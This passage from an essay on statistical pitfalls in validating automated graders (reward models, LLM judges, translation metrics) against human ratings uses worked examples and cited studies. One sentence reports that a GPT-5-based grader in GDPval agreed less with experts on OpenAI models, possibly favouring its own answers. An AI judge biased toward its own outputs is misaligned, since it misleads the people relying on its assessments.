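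The common slope also affects $r_{rm}$. Suppose a grader orders the answers to two prompts perfectly, but its scores spread ten times as widely for one prompt as for the other. If the human ratings spread equally for both, $r_{rm}$ is 0.77 instead of 1. Adding or subtracting a different constant for each person leaves the value unchanged, but other linear transformations that differ between people can change it, contrary to what Bakdash and Marusich write.

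Rater noise also lowers the ceiling on explained variance more within prompts than overall. If each rating in the running example had an error variance of 0.2, the reliability of the ratings would be 1/1.2 = 0.83 when pooled across prompts and 0.2/0.4 = 0.50 within prompts. A grader with a within-prompt r² of 0.40 would then explain 80% of the variance it could. Researchers therefore need to calculate the ceiling at the same level as the correlation.

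### Correlation between system averages

Many studies average each system's human and automated ratings over all prompts, then correlate the two sets of averages. These system-level correlations are usually much higher than those for single answers, because averaging cancels errors that differ from one answer to the next.

Suppose a system's general quality accounts for 5% of the variance within prompts, close to what Anand found for systems on MT-Bench. The other 95% comes from how well each system happened to do on each prompt. A grader detects general quality as well as people do but knows nothing about the rest, and its own scores contain just as much unrelated variation. Its correlation with the ratings of single answers is 0.05. For averages over $M$ prompts, the correlation is

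$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95/M}.$$

With 100 prompts, the correlation between the systems' average grader scores and their average human ratings is 0.84, so the grader explains 71% of the variance between systems. The same grader explains 0.25% of the variance in single answers within prompts. The 71% figure is the right one for deciding which system is better on average, but it is almost no help in deciding which of two answers is better.

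BLEU scores a translation by counting the word sequences it shares with a human one. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings of translations into English was above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for single passages. The paper suggests that such a metric may detect bad translations without being able to separate average ones from good ones.

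System-level correlations are often calculated from very few points. *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024) had between two and 20 systems per condition, and the smallest sets were sometimes too small for statistically significant results. With two systems, the correlation is always 1 or −1. With five, correlations between unrelated sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.5.

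One unusual system can also create a high correlation alone. Suppose four systems have these averages:

| System | Human average | Grader average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 7 |

The correlation between the grader's scores and the human ratings is zero across the four systems. Adding a fifth system that both people and the grader score 1 raises it to 0.96, although the grader still cannot rank the other four. A rank correlation would rise only to 0.56. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites a 2020 study that found this kind of distortion in evaluations of translation metrics.

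### Sentinel metrics in machine translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automated translation metrics with human ratings every year. The source passage corresponds to the prompt, and each translation to an answer. In early years, people ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so all comparisons were within a source. Once people began rating each translation separately, researchers could pool translations of different sources, and the organisers did so in 2021 and 2023.

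Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested what pooling rewards. They trained "sentinel metrics", which predict human ratings from deliberately incomplete information. One read only the source passage and never saw the translation it scored, much like the prompt-only grader. Another read only the translation, so it could judge fluency but not whether the meaning was right. Perrella and colleagues added both to the 2023 results for Chinese-to-English translation and ranked all the metrics by their correlation with human ratings:

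| Metric | Rank, all translations pooled | Rank, grouped by source |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble (trained on human ratings) | 1 | 2 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4 with a prompt) | 7 | 1 |

When scores were pooled across source texts, a sentinel metric that was given only the source text, not the translations, outranked a GPT-4 judge that was given the translations. Grouping the scores by source text put the judge first and the sentinel last. Metrics share a rank if the test could not distinguish them.

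The source-only sentinel succeeded because some passages are harder to translate and get worse translations. Predicting which ones is legitimate if the aim is to flag passages for a human translator. Perrella and colleagues also acknowledge that pooling is the only method that tests whether a metric can recognise good and bad translations in absolute terms. However, pooled results also partly reflect how well the metric guesses difficulty.

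They suspect that the leading trained metrics make such guesses too. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated at 0.750 with the source-only sentinel's scores but at only 0.650 with the human ratings. This suggests guessing but doesn't prove it, because the two metrics had similar designs and shared much of their training data, and because a metric that judged quality well would also correlate somewhat with difficulty.

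### WMT since 2024

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the two measures that WMT adopted in 2024 and kept in 2025. For single translations, the organisers now compare only translations of the same source, as Perrella and colleagues recommended, and count the pairs on which the metric and the human ratings agree. A tie in the metric's scores counts as agreement if the human ratings also tie. For systems, they use soft pairwise accuracy, which gives a metric more credit when its scores and the human ratings support the same conclusion with similar statistical certainty.

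The 2025 evaluation included general-purpose language models as judges, along with the translation-only sentinel and an updated version of the source-only one. These are averages over 14 language pairs:

| Grader | What it reads | Accuracy for systems | Accuracy for single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Source and translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
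| YiSi-1 | Translation and a human translation | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| Translation-only sentinel | Translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only sentinel | Source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy for systems, but for single translations it did no better than a program that was not given the source. The two columns are not on the same scale. Guessing gives about 0.5 for systems, while *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) reports 0.33 for a random metric on the measure with ties. The source-only sentinel scores below 0.33 because it gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it predicts only ties and is correct only when the human ratings tie.

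The treatment of ties may explain part of the language models' poor results. Metrics with finely graded scores almost never produce exact ties, so the organisers count two scores as tied if the gap between them is below a threshold, which they choose for each metric to maximise its accuracy on the test data. Perrella and colleagues showed that this favours finely graded scores over whole-number ones. They added random amounts to GEMBA-MQM's scores that were small enough to reorder only the translations it had tied. On test data without human ties, the altered version would rank second and the original second to last. Language models often give round scores, so they may be at the same disadvantage. Lavie and colleagues do not settle the cause, and also mention harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages as possible explanations.

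System-level results still depend on which systems are in the test. Some translation systems are tuned to score well on automated metrics. When Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis on a selection of systems to examine this problem, the results rose from 0.572 to 0.684 for the translation-only sentinel and from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, a trained metric.

Other evaluations now separate the levels in a similar way. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* uses a rank correlation within each source and soft pairwise accuracy for systems. For its next evaluation, WMT (2026) has added the task of detecting passages whose translations contain no errors. Grouping by source cannot test this, because the best of several translations may still contain mistakes, so the task requires an absolute judgement.

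### Reward models and graded ratings

Published accuracies for reward models measure choices between answers, not agreement with numerical ratings. A comparison with graded ratings needs to specify whether it uses all answers, answers to the same prompt, or system averages. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model judge with graded ratings mainly by system averages. Their results illustrate the risks for reward models too.

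Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all of them on several criteria. Human raters scored 60 of them from 1 to 5, with three raters for each. Claude's ranking of the five models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 21 would agree with the human ranking at least that well, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

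Han and colleagues conclude that such judges are better suited to eliminating weak models than to replacing human raters. Their evidence is that the judge and the human raters put the same two models at the bottom. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten.

The judge's coherence score had the highest correlation with the overall human ranking of the models, at 0.67. But the judge gave the same coherence score to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people rated, so the score could hardly distinguish between them. Four of the models had average coherence scores within 0.006 points of each other on a five-point scale. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so these tiny gaps affected it as much as large ones would have.

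The human averages were also unreliable because each model's average came from only 12 interpretations and no two models shared an excerpt. A model could therefore rank higher because its excerpts were easier. Using a reward model as the grader would make this design even less reliable. Prompt offsets cancel out of comparisons between systems that answer the same prompts, because they shift every average equally. But if each system answers 12 different prompts, offsets with a variance of 2 give the averages a standard deviation of 0.41, even if all the systems are equally good.

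## What high agreement between raters does to the numbers

When independent raters agree closely, noise in their ratings can explain little of an automated grader's poor match with them. In Tiwari's study, correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.967 and ranged from 0.939 to 0.990. The average of all nine raters had a reliability of 0.996, which puts the noise ceiling for a correlation at 0.998. The two language models' correlations were only 0.275 and 0.340. Correcting for rater noise adds about 0.001 to each, so almost the entire shortfall comes from the models.

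If the ratings had been as unreliable as those in the perceived-safety study, correcting for unreliability would have raised a correlation of 0.340 to 0.47, and it would have been unclear how much to trust the correction. High agreement removes that doubt, but it does not show that the result would hold for other items or that thousands of ratings make a large sample.

### Item spread raises both figures

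Suppose a rater's errors have a variance of 0.10 and a grader's errors have a variance of 0.25. One team tests the grader on items whose true scores have a variance of 1. Another team uses the same rater and grader but picks items closer in quality, with a true-score variance of 0.25.

| | Varied items | Similar items |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 1/1.10 = 0.91 | 0.25/0.35 = 0.71 |
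| Grader's r² with true scores | 1/1.25 = 0.80 | 0.25/0.50 = 0.50 |
| Grader's r² with one rater | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Grader's PRMSE without rescaling | 0.75 | 0 |
| Grader's typical error | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first team would report a more consistent rater and a better grader, although each made errors of the same size in both tests. On the similar items, the grader's unadjusted scores predict the true scores no better than a constant guess. Correcting for rater noise cannot remove the gap between the tests, because the r² with true scores contains no rater noise and still falls from 0.80 to 0.50.

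Testing specialists call this effect range restriction. If the size of the grader's errors stays the same, the ratio $r^2/(1-r^2)$ for true scores is proportional to the true-score variance. The ratio is 4 for the varied items and 1 for the similar items, which have a quarter of the variance. Items with half the variance of the varied items would have a ratio of 2 and an $r^2$ of 0.67. Anyone who knows the spread of the items in a published study and of their own items can use this to estimate how the published $r^2$ would change on their own items.

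Zhu's simulations show that a wider spread in answer quality can hide a judge's lower accuracy. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate had nearly the same reliability coefficient (0.451 and 0.457), because the less accurate judge marked answers that varied more in quality. Zhu recommends reporting the standard deviation of the correct marks with any reliability coefficient.

A team can raise both the agreement between raters and a grader's r² by testing the grader on some excellent answers and some terrible ones, so high values of both are not two separate pieces of evidence for the grader. In Tiwari's data, a correlation of 0.967 between raters means that the variance between answers was about 29 times the residual variance. Careful raters, answers of very uneven quality, or both could produce that ratio. A wide spread in quality raises a grader's r² only if the grader's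 scores follow the true scores, and the two language models' scores mostly did not.

The effect is harder to isolate in real data. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* gives two correlations between human and judge ratings of how guarded each of 25 models was. The correlation was 0.78 when the judges' averages covered only the 300 samples that people had rated, and 0.63 when they covered all 2,500. The 300 samples were deliberately chosen to span a wide range, which may explain part of the difference. But people and judges also rated the same samples in the first calculation, so an unusual sample moved both averages in the same direction.

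Research on translation and text generation has found the same pattern for whole systems. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes studies in which automated metrics identified poor systems fairly well but correlated less strongly with human ratings among the best systems or among similar ones. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examined outliers, translation systems far worse or better than the rest, which can raise a correlation as the five-system example showed. For some language pairs, such as Lithuanian to English, the correlation remained high without the outliers, so researchers need to recalculate it without them rather than assume it will fall sharply.

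The same pattern holds for comparisons between pairs of answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which, and OpenAI trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures were highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

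As AI models improve, an automated grader's agreement with people can fall even if the grader hasn't changed. Item spread may not be the only cause in this study. The grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts on the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that language models often favour their own answers.

### Many ratings, few items

Six people who rate 50 items produce 300 ratings. If they agree closely, the last five ratings of each item mostly repeat the first. The design effect measures how much precision this costs when researchers estimate an average rating. With $m$ raters per item and a single-rating ICC of $\rho$, it is

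$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

For six raters and an ICC of 0.9, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 ratings are equivalent to about 300/5.5 = 55 ratings of different items. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise that figure only to 56. If the ICC were 0.2, the design effect would be 2 and the same 300 ratings would be equivalent to 150.

For a correlation between the grader's scores and the consensus ratings, the sample size is the number of items. The usual 95% interval converts the correlation to another scale, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converts the results back:

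$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

For a correlation of 0.85 and 50 items, the interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.91, so the grader might explain from 56% to 83% of the variance. Wrongly entering 300 as the sample size would narrow the interval to between 0.82 and 0.88.

The team could have learned more by having 300 items rated once each. Single ratings are noisier, so the correlation would drop to about 0.81, but its interval would be about half as wide. The team would still need second ratings for some items to estimate reliability.

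#### Resampling by item

Bootstrap intervals avoid the formula by simulating the selection of items. Researchers draw 50 items at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keep all the human ratings and the grader's score for each item drawn. They recalculate the correlation, repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual ratings as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow.

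Tiwari resampled answers 5,000 times and got wide intervals, 0.145 to 0.405 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.178 to 0.491 for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the study had 2,700 human ratings. Treating those ratings as independent would have narrowed Qwen's interval to about 0.31 to 0.37.

Even Tiwari's intervals may be too narrow, because the 300 answers came from 100 questions. If a model misjudges one answer to a question, it may misjudge the other two for the same reason. Resampling whole questions would allow for this. Zhu did this with 180 answers to 13 questions and got a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.9% for the judge's error rate of 4.72%. Treating all 1,800 of the judge's verdicts as independent would have given about 3.7% to 5.7%. The judge's errors were clustered, with five of the 130 checklist points accounting for 25 of the 85 errors.

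Comparing two graders on the same items requires a confidence interval for the difference between their correlations. Tiwari concludes that Qwen agreed with people better than LLaMA did, with a correlation 0.065 higher. On the published figures, a standard test for two correlations that share the same human ratings gives a p-value of about 0.2, so this gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence that Qwen had a lower average error (18.6 points, compared with 27.7 for LLaMA) is much stronger.

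Patwardhan and colleagues computed the intervals in *GDPval* by resampling the grades given to each piece of work while keeping the same pieces of work. The intervals therefore show how much agreement might change if people or the grader assessed the same work again, but not how much it might change with other tasks.

#### Twenty-four science talks

Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Audience Engagement*, recruited 60 people to rate the first fifth of the transcripts of science talks. They split the raters into two groups, each of which rated 12 talks. Across the 24 talks, the average human ratings correlated with the language models' ratings at 0.69. Schmälzle and colleagues concluded that they could use the models with confidence, and applied them to 128 talks.

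The formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.86, so the models may explain anywhere from 16% to 73% of the variance in the human averages. Schmälzle and colleagues say that recruiting more raters would bring no further benefit. That is roughly right, but adding more talks would have narrowed the interval.

The paper leaves unclear how closely individual raters agreed. It reports ICCs of 0.92 and 0.86 for the two groups as ICC(2,1), the form for single ratings, but its text describes them as the reliability of the group averages. If they are for averages of 30 people, the reliability of one rater was only about 0.28 in one group and 0.17 in the other. These lower values seem more plausible for people who read 12 excerpts in about 20 minutes. Either way, the noise ceiling for the correlation is at least 0.93, so rater noise explains little of the shortfall.

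### Raters too similar to tell apart

Researchers may also want to know whose judgement a grader follows. One approach is to fit a regression that predicts the grader's scores from the ratings of two people, then compare the weights. Regression can separate the two raters only through items they rated differently, and raters who correlate at 0.967 rarely differ by much. The variance inflation factor measures the loss of precision:

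$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{1}{1-r^2}=\frac{1}{1-0.967^2}\approx 15 .$$

Each weight's standard error is therefore about 3.9 times as large as it would be if the raters were uncorrelated. If all nine of Tiwari's raters were in one regression and every pair had the average correlation, the factor would be about 27.

Suppose all scores are measured in standard deviations, and a grader follows rater 1 with a weight of 0.6 and ignores rater 2. With 50 items, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.5 for rater 1's weight and from about −0.9 to 0.9 for rater 2's. The interval for the sum of the weights would be much narrower, from 0.37 to 0.83. The study could show that the grader's scores rise with the raters' scores, but not which rater the grader follows.

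The same overlap can make a good rater look useless. If a regression already contains one rater's scores, adding a second rater's nearly identical scores hardly changes R², whichever rater has better judgement. To find out which rater the grader follows, researchers would need either about 15 times as many items of the same kind or items chosen because the raters disagree on them.

### High percentage agreement with little variance

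Correlations fall when ratings hardly vary, but percentage agreement can stay high. Suppose a person and a grader each pass or fail the same 100 answers, and each passes three that the other fails. They agree on 94% of the answers, but the correlation between their ratings is lower if each passes nearly all the answers than if each passes half.

| | Nearly all pass | Half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 92 | 47 |
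| Both fail | 2 | 47 |
| One passes, one fails | 6 | 6 |
| Agreement | 94% | 94% |
| r² | 0.14 | 0.77 |

The person passed 95 of the 100 answers, so a program that passed everything would agree with the person 95% of the time, compared with 94% for the grader. The 94% is still useful to someone who cares about the total number of changed decisions, but someone who wants a grader to find unacceptable answers needs to know that it missed three of the five that the person failed.

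Lopsided results may also have raised the agreement figures for weaker models in *GDPval*. If two experts each prefer a professional's work to a model's 90% of the time, and choose independently, they would agree on 82% of comparisons. If each preferred it half the time, they would agree on only 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues mention this effect, noting that experts are less likely to prefer the weaker models' work.

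#### Managers' ratings near the top of the scale

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) compared ratings from 16 managers with those from a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The managers and the judge rated a model's decisions in ten business scenarios on four criteria, each from 1 to 5. The managers' ratings averaged 4.58, close to the maximum, while the judge's averaged 3.53.

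The judge was within one point of the managers' average in 57.5% of the 40 cases, which Ozturk Birim and colleagues call acceptable practical agreement. A program that gave every decision a 4 would have done better, coming within one point at least 79% of the time. This is because the managers' averages had a mean only 0.42 points below the maximum of 5, so at most 21% of them can have been below 3.

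The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' averages, so it ranked the cases much better than a constant could. Pairs of managers had an average rank correlation of only 0.158, but a fairer benchmark is one manager's correlation with the average of the other 15. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate of about 0.34 for that correlation, still well below the judge's.

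The result is also less certain than its p-value of less than 0.001 suggests, because the 40 cases came from only ten scenarios. If all 40 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would be roughly 0.52 to 0.84. With ten independent observations, it would be 0.16 to 0.93. The width of the right interval is probably between these two.

The correlation was 0.530, and not statistically significant, on the criterion of how easily a manager could act on the decision. Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute this to scores near the maximum, which left little variance to rank. That may be part of the explanation, since the judge's scores were also higher on this criterion than on the others. But the managers' average was even closer to the maximum for how well the decisions respected the stated constraints (4.66, compared with 4.61), and the correlation there was 0.898. With only ten scenarios,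 the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

### Test sets with only unanimous items

Some researchers deal with disagreement by testing a grader only on items that all the raters scored the same. This removes noise, but it also favours clear cases. Suppose each answer has its own probability of passing with a randomly chosen rater, which is its true score, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If three people rate every answer, they will be unanimous on half of them. Answers with probabilities near 0 or 1 are more likely to be kept, so the variance of the true scores is 40% higher among the unanimous answers than among all the answers.

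Take a grader that explains half the variance in true scores over the full set:

| | All answers | Unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's r² with true scores | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Grader's r² with the average rating | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Highest possible r² with the average rating | 0.60 | 0.77 |

When only the answers on which all three raters agree are kept, the grader's r² with the human ratings rises by half, even though its errors stay the same size. A calculation based on those ratings would put the ceiling on r² at 1, because the raters agree perfectly. The real ceiling is 0.77, because some of that agreement was due to chance. A fourth rater would agree with the other three only 80% of the time.

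Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) used this kind of selection in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* Three experts had rated 320 short arguments as low, medium or high on 15 qualities, such as clarity and credibility. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.40 for the experts and 0.37 for a separate group of students. Because agreement was so low, the researchers compared the language models only with unanimous ratings, which left 53 to 136 arguments per quality for the experts and 81 to 130 for the students.

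PaLM 2, a Google model, reached an alpha of up to 0.71 on these subsets. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues describe its agreement with experts as moderately high and recommend using language models to rate arguments automatically. But the models would then also have to rate the arguments that people disagree about, which made up more than half of the data for every quality. The results on unanimous arguments can't show how well the models would rate the disputed ones.

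Selecting ratings for agreement also raised the students' alpha, which was 0.37. For 163 arguments with more than three student ratings, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three that agreed most. If four students rate an argument and one dissents, this procedure drops the dissenting rating and records unanimity. The researchers acknowledge that this selection may help explain why the students agreed slightly more than the experts on most qualities.

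Unanimous items are still useful as a minimum test, because an ambiguous target cannot explain a grader's failures on them. GPT-3.5 failed on some of these items. Its ratings differed systematically from the experts' on whether arguments gave enough support for their conclusions and enough rebuttal of objections.

Removing disputed items can also change a comparison between people and machines. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three human examiners and three language models mark the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 2.1 times as high for the models as for the examiners. Without three disputed answers to one question, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. Keeping all 15 answers but leaving out one examiner raised alpha for the other two to 0.76, within the range for pairs of models. With so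 few answers, the study can't establish whether the question was unusually hard to mark or whether that examiner would disagree on other questions too. Reporting results with and without the disputed answers would still show readers how much the comparison depends on them.

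## When raters and grader rely on the same surface features

When raters agree closely and an automated grader predicts their ratings well, researchers often conclude that the grader measures the quality the raters were judging. The argument has three steps:

1. The raters agree, so their ratings reflect something about the items and not personal taste.
2. The researchers asked for ratings of quality, so that something is quality.
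3. The grader's scores predict the ratings, so the grader measures quality too.

High agreement with human raters shows that a grader can predict their ratings, but not that the ratings or the grader measure quality. Raters can agree because they all reward the same irrelevant feature, and a grader can predict their ratings from any feature that correlates with quality.

### Three explanations for a high r²

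Suppose several raters give identical ratings to a set of answers. Better answers in the set tend to be longer, so length and quality have a correlation of 0.8. At least three different situations could produce a high r²:

- **The grader uses a correlated cue.** The raters judge only quality, and the grader counts words. It explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in ratings.
- **Both use the cue.** The raters give equal weight to quality and length, and the grader again counts words. It now explains 90% of the variance.
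- **The raters share an error.** They all favour answers whose conclusions they like, and this accounts for half the variance in their ratings. A grader trained on those ratings reproduces them exactly, including the error.

The table shows what happens if someone then tests each grader on new answers whose length has nothing to do with their quality.

| | r² with ratings, old answers | r² with ratings, new answers | r² with quality, old answers | r² with quality, new answers |
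|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader uses a correlated cue | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Both use the cue | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Raters share an error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The raters agree perfectly in every row, so the noise ceiling is always 1 and their agreement doesn't indicate which situation applies. If the raters judge only quality, testing the word counter on new answers reveals that it doesn't measure quality. If they also reward length, the word counter still explains half the variance in their ratings. To detect an error that all the raters share, researchers need a measure of quality other than the ratings.

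### Ratings and accuracy in a forecasting tournament

Forecasting provides such a measure, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a geopolitical forecasting tournament to compare the features of explanations that people rate highly with the features that accompany accurate forecasts. Participants gave a probability for each event and could explain it in writing. Other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 of these explanations from 1 to 5, following a checklist of good forecasting practice.

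GPT-4o also scored each explanation for 60 reasoning patterns, such as statistical reasoning or extreme confidence. A regression fitted to earlier seasons combined these scores into a single prediction of accuracy.

| | Correlation with average human rating | Correlation with forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length (square root of word count) | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| Average human rating | 1 | 0.07 |
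| Combined pattern score | 0.17 | 0.23 |

A grader that only counted words would explain 38% of the variance in the average ratings and almost none of the variance in accuracy. Collecting more ratings per explanation would raise the 38%, because averaging cancels the raters' individual errors but not a preference they share. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.33 on average, and each explanation had about 11 ratings. The attenuation formula implies that length explains roughly 15% of the variance in one rater's scores, 38% for the average of 11 raters and 45% for an unlimited number.

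Karvetski and colleagues also fitted two regressions with the same predictors, one for human ratings and one for accuracy. Length had the largest weight for ratings but a small negative weight for accuracy. Extreme confidence had the largest weight for accuracy, which was negative, and almost no weight for ratings. Across all predictors, the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.06.

The pattern score had two advantages over the raters. GPT-4o was given both the forecast and the explanation, but the raters saw only the explanation, so they couldn't check one of the patterns, whether the two fitted together. The regression was also fitted to accuracy, while the raters applied a checklist. All the correlations with accuracy are low partly because chance affects whether any single forecast turns out well.

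In the full tournament data, forecasters who wrote longer explanations were somewhat more accurate on average (a correlation of 0.24), but length barely predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts. In a separate experiment with 42,809 explanations, people's ratings of helpfulness predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better than the pattern score did (0.19 compared with 0.16). The poor result for human ratings may therefore depend on the checklist, the raters or the setting.

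### Comparing a grader with a cue-only baseline

Most validation studies have no outside measure of quality, but they can still test whether a grader predicts ratings better than an obvious cue does. The simplest test is to compare the grader with a cue-only baseline, which predicts the ratings from the cue alone. If word count explains 36% of the variance and a language-model judge explains 38%, the judge may add little beyond word count.

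A stricter test puts both predictors in one regression. Suppose the ratings correlate at 0.8 with the grader's scores and at 0.6 with length, and the grader's scores correlate at 0.7 with length. Together, the two predictors explain

$$R^2=\frac{0.8^2+0.6^2-2(0.8)(0.6)(0.7)}{1-0.7^2}=0.64 .$$

Length alone explains 0.36 of the variance in the ratings, so the grader adds 0.28 to R². Partial R² is that increase divided by the variance that length leaves unexplained, or 0.28/0.64 = 0.44. The square root of partial R², 0.67, is the partial correlation between the grader's scores and the ratings with length held constant.

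Commonality analysis splits the whole variance in the ratings in the same way:

| Part of the variance in ratings | Share |
|---|---|
| Explained only by the grader | 0.28 |
| Explained only by length | 0.00 |
| Explained by either one | 0.36 |
| Unexplained | 0.36 |

Length can therefore account for 0.36 of the grader's r² of 0.64, but not for the remaining 0.28. The shared part can also be negative. Suppose length is unrelated to the ratings, but the grader's scores correlate at 0.6 with both length and the ratings. The grader then explains 0.36 of the variance alone and 0.56 once length is in the regression, so the shared part is −0.20. Here the grader's scores rise with length although people's ratings do not, and subtracting a suitable multiple of length from the scores would make them correlate more strongly with the ratings.

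These methods control only for what the researchers measured, in the form they measured it. In the forecasting data, the square root of word count explained 38% of the variance in ratings, but raw word count explained only 23%. A team that used raw word count as its baseline could credit a grader with skill that was really a preference for length. These methods also cannot remove an error that all the raters share if no predictor captures it, because the error is in the ratings.

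### Does controlling for length remove real quality?

Good answers often need to be longer. A thorough medical answer, for example, mentions more warning signs than a careless one, so controlling for length arguably understates how well a grader detects thoroughness.

A drop in r² after matching answers on length does not prove that a grader was using length. For example, consider a grader that does not use length and whose scores equal quality, with a variance of 1, plus random error, with a variance of 0.25. Its r² with quality is 0.80. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.8, only 36% of the variance in quality remains among answers of equal length. Testing the grader on those answers alone therefore lowers r² to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.25) = 0.59.

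The shared 0.36 in the commonality analysis is ambiguous for the same reason. It may come from quality that takes more words to express, a preference for longer answers, or both. Researchers can report the total r² and the added R² together, but they cannot use ratings of existing answers to determine how much of the shared part comes from each.

Deliberately varying the length of responses provides better evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared models' scores under several verbosity conditions and estimated how scores changed with length. It reported length-adjusted scores beside the original ones, so readers can see how much a ranking depends on the adjustment. Some doubt remains about whether length itself affects the scores, because a model that writes more may also include more of what a patient needs.

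### A regression with a separate length effect for each grader

It is easier to determine whether an automated grader rewards length more than people do. Researchers can test this with the regression framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The framework, described in the institute's *LLM judges on trial*, aims to assess the grader and answer the original research question in one analysis. Dubois and colleagues give the equations in the underlying paper.

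For comparisons between two answers, let $p$ be the probability that a grader prefers the first one. The model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{pair}}+\beta_{\text{grader}}+\gamma_{\text{grader}}\,\Delta L .$$

The pair term captures which two AI systems wrote the answers, and the grader term captures a grader's tendency to pick whichever answer comes first. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, and each grader, human or automated, has its own slope $\gamma$. For example, if the slope per 100 tokens (word fragments) is 0.2 for a person and 0.5 for an automated grader, an extra 100 tokens raises an answer's chance of being picked from 50% to 55% with the person and from 50% to 62% with the automated grader.

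The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each slope. It also assumes that the slopes come from a common distribution, which makes the estimates more stable for graders with few ratings. Researchers can fit the model with and without the length term and check which version predicts held-out data better.

Dubois and colleagues also use the framework to find out why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially when they removed each grader's average leniency.

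All of Dubois and colleagues' data are simulated, so the paper demonstrates the method without measuring how much real graders favour length. In the length example, the automated grader had a positive slope, and they infer that it favours longer answers whatever their quality. The regression alone does not justify that inference, because it accounts for which system wrote each answer but not for how good the answer is. The slope will also be positive if a system's longer answers are its better ones. The gap between the human and automated slopes is more informative, since both graders saw the same answers, but it cannot reveal a preference for length that people and the grader share equally.

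### When language models agree with each other

Agreement among several language models raises the same problem as agreement among people, because models trained on similar data may share the same preferences. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models rated every answer on three criteria. The last column of the table applies Spearman's full formula, which divides the published model–human correlation by the square root of the product of the model–model and human–human correlations. The result estimates how an unlimited panel of such models would correlate with an unlimited panel of such people.

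| Criterion | Two models | Two people | Model and person | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

For linguistic acceptability, the models agreed with each other about as well as the people did, but the models' consensus would explain only about a third of the variance in the human consensus (0.58²). For task quality, which raters could check against stated requirements, it would explain about 70%.

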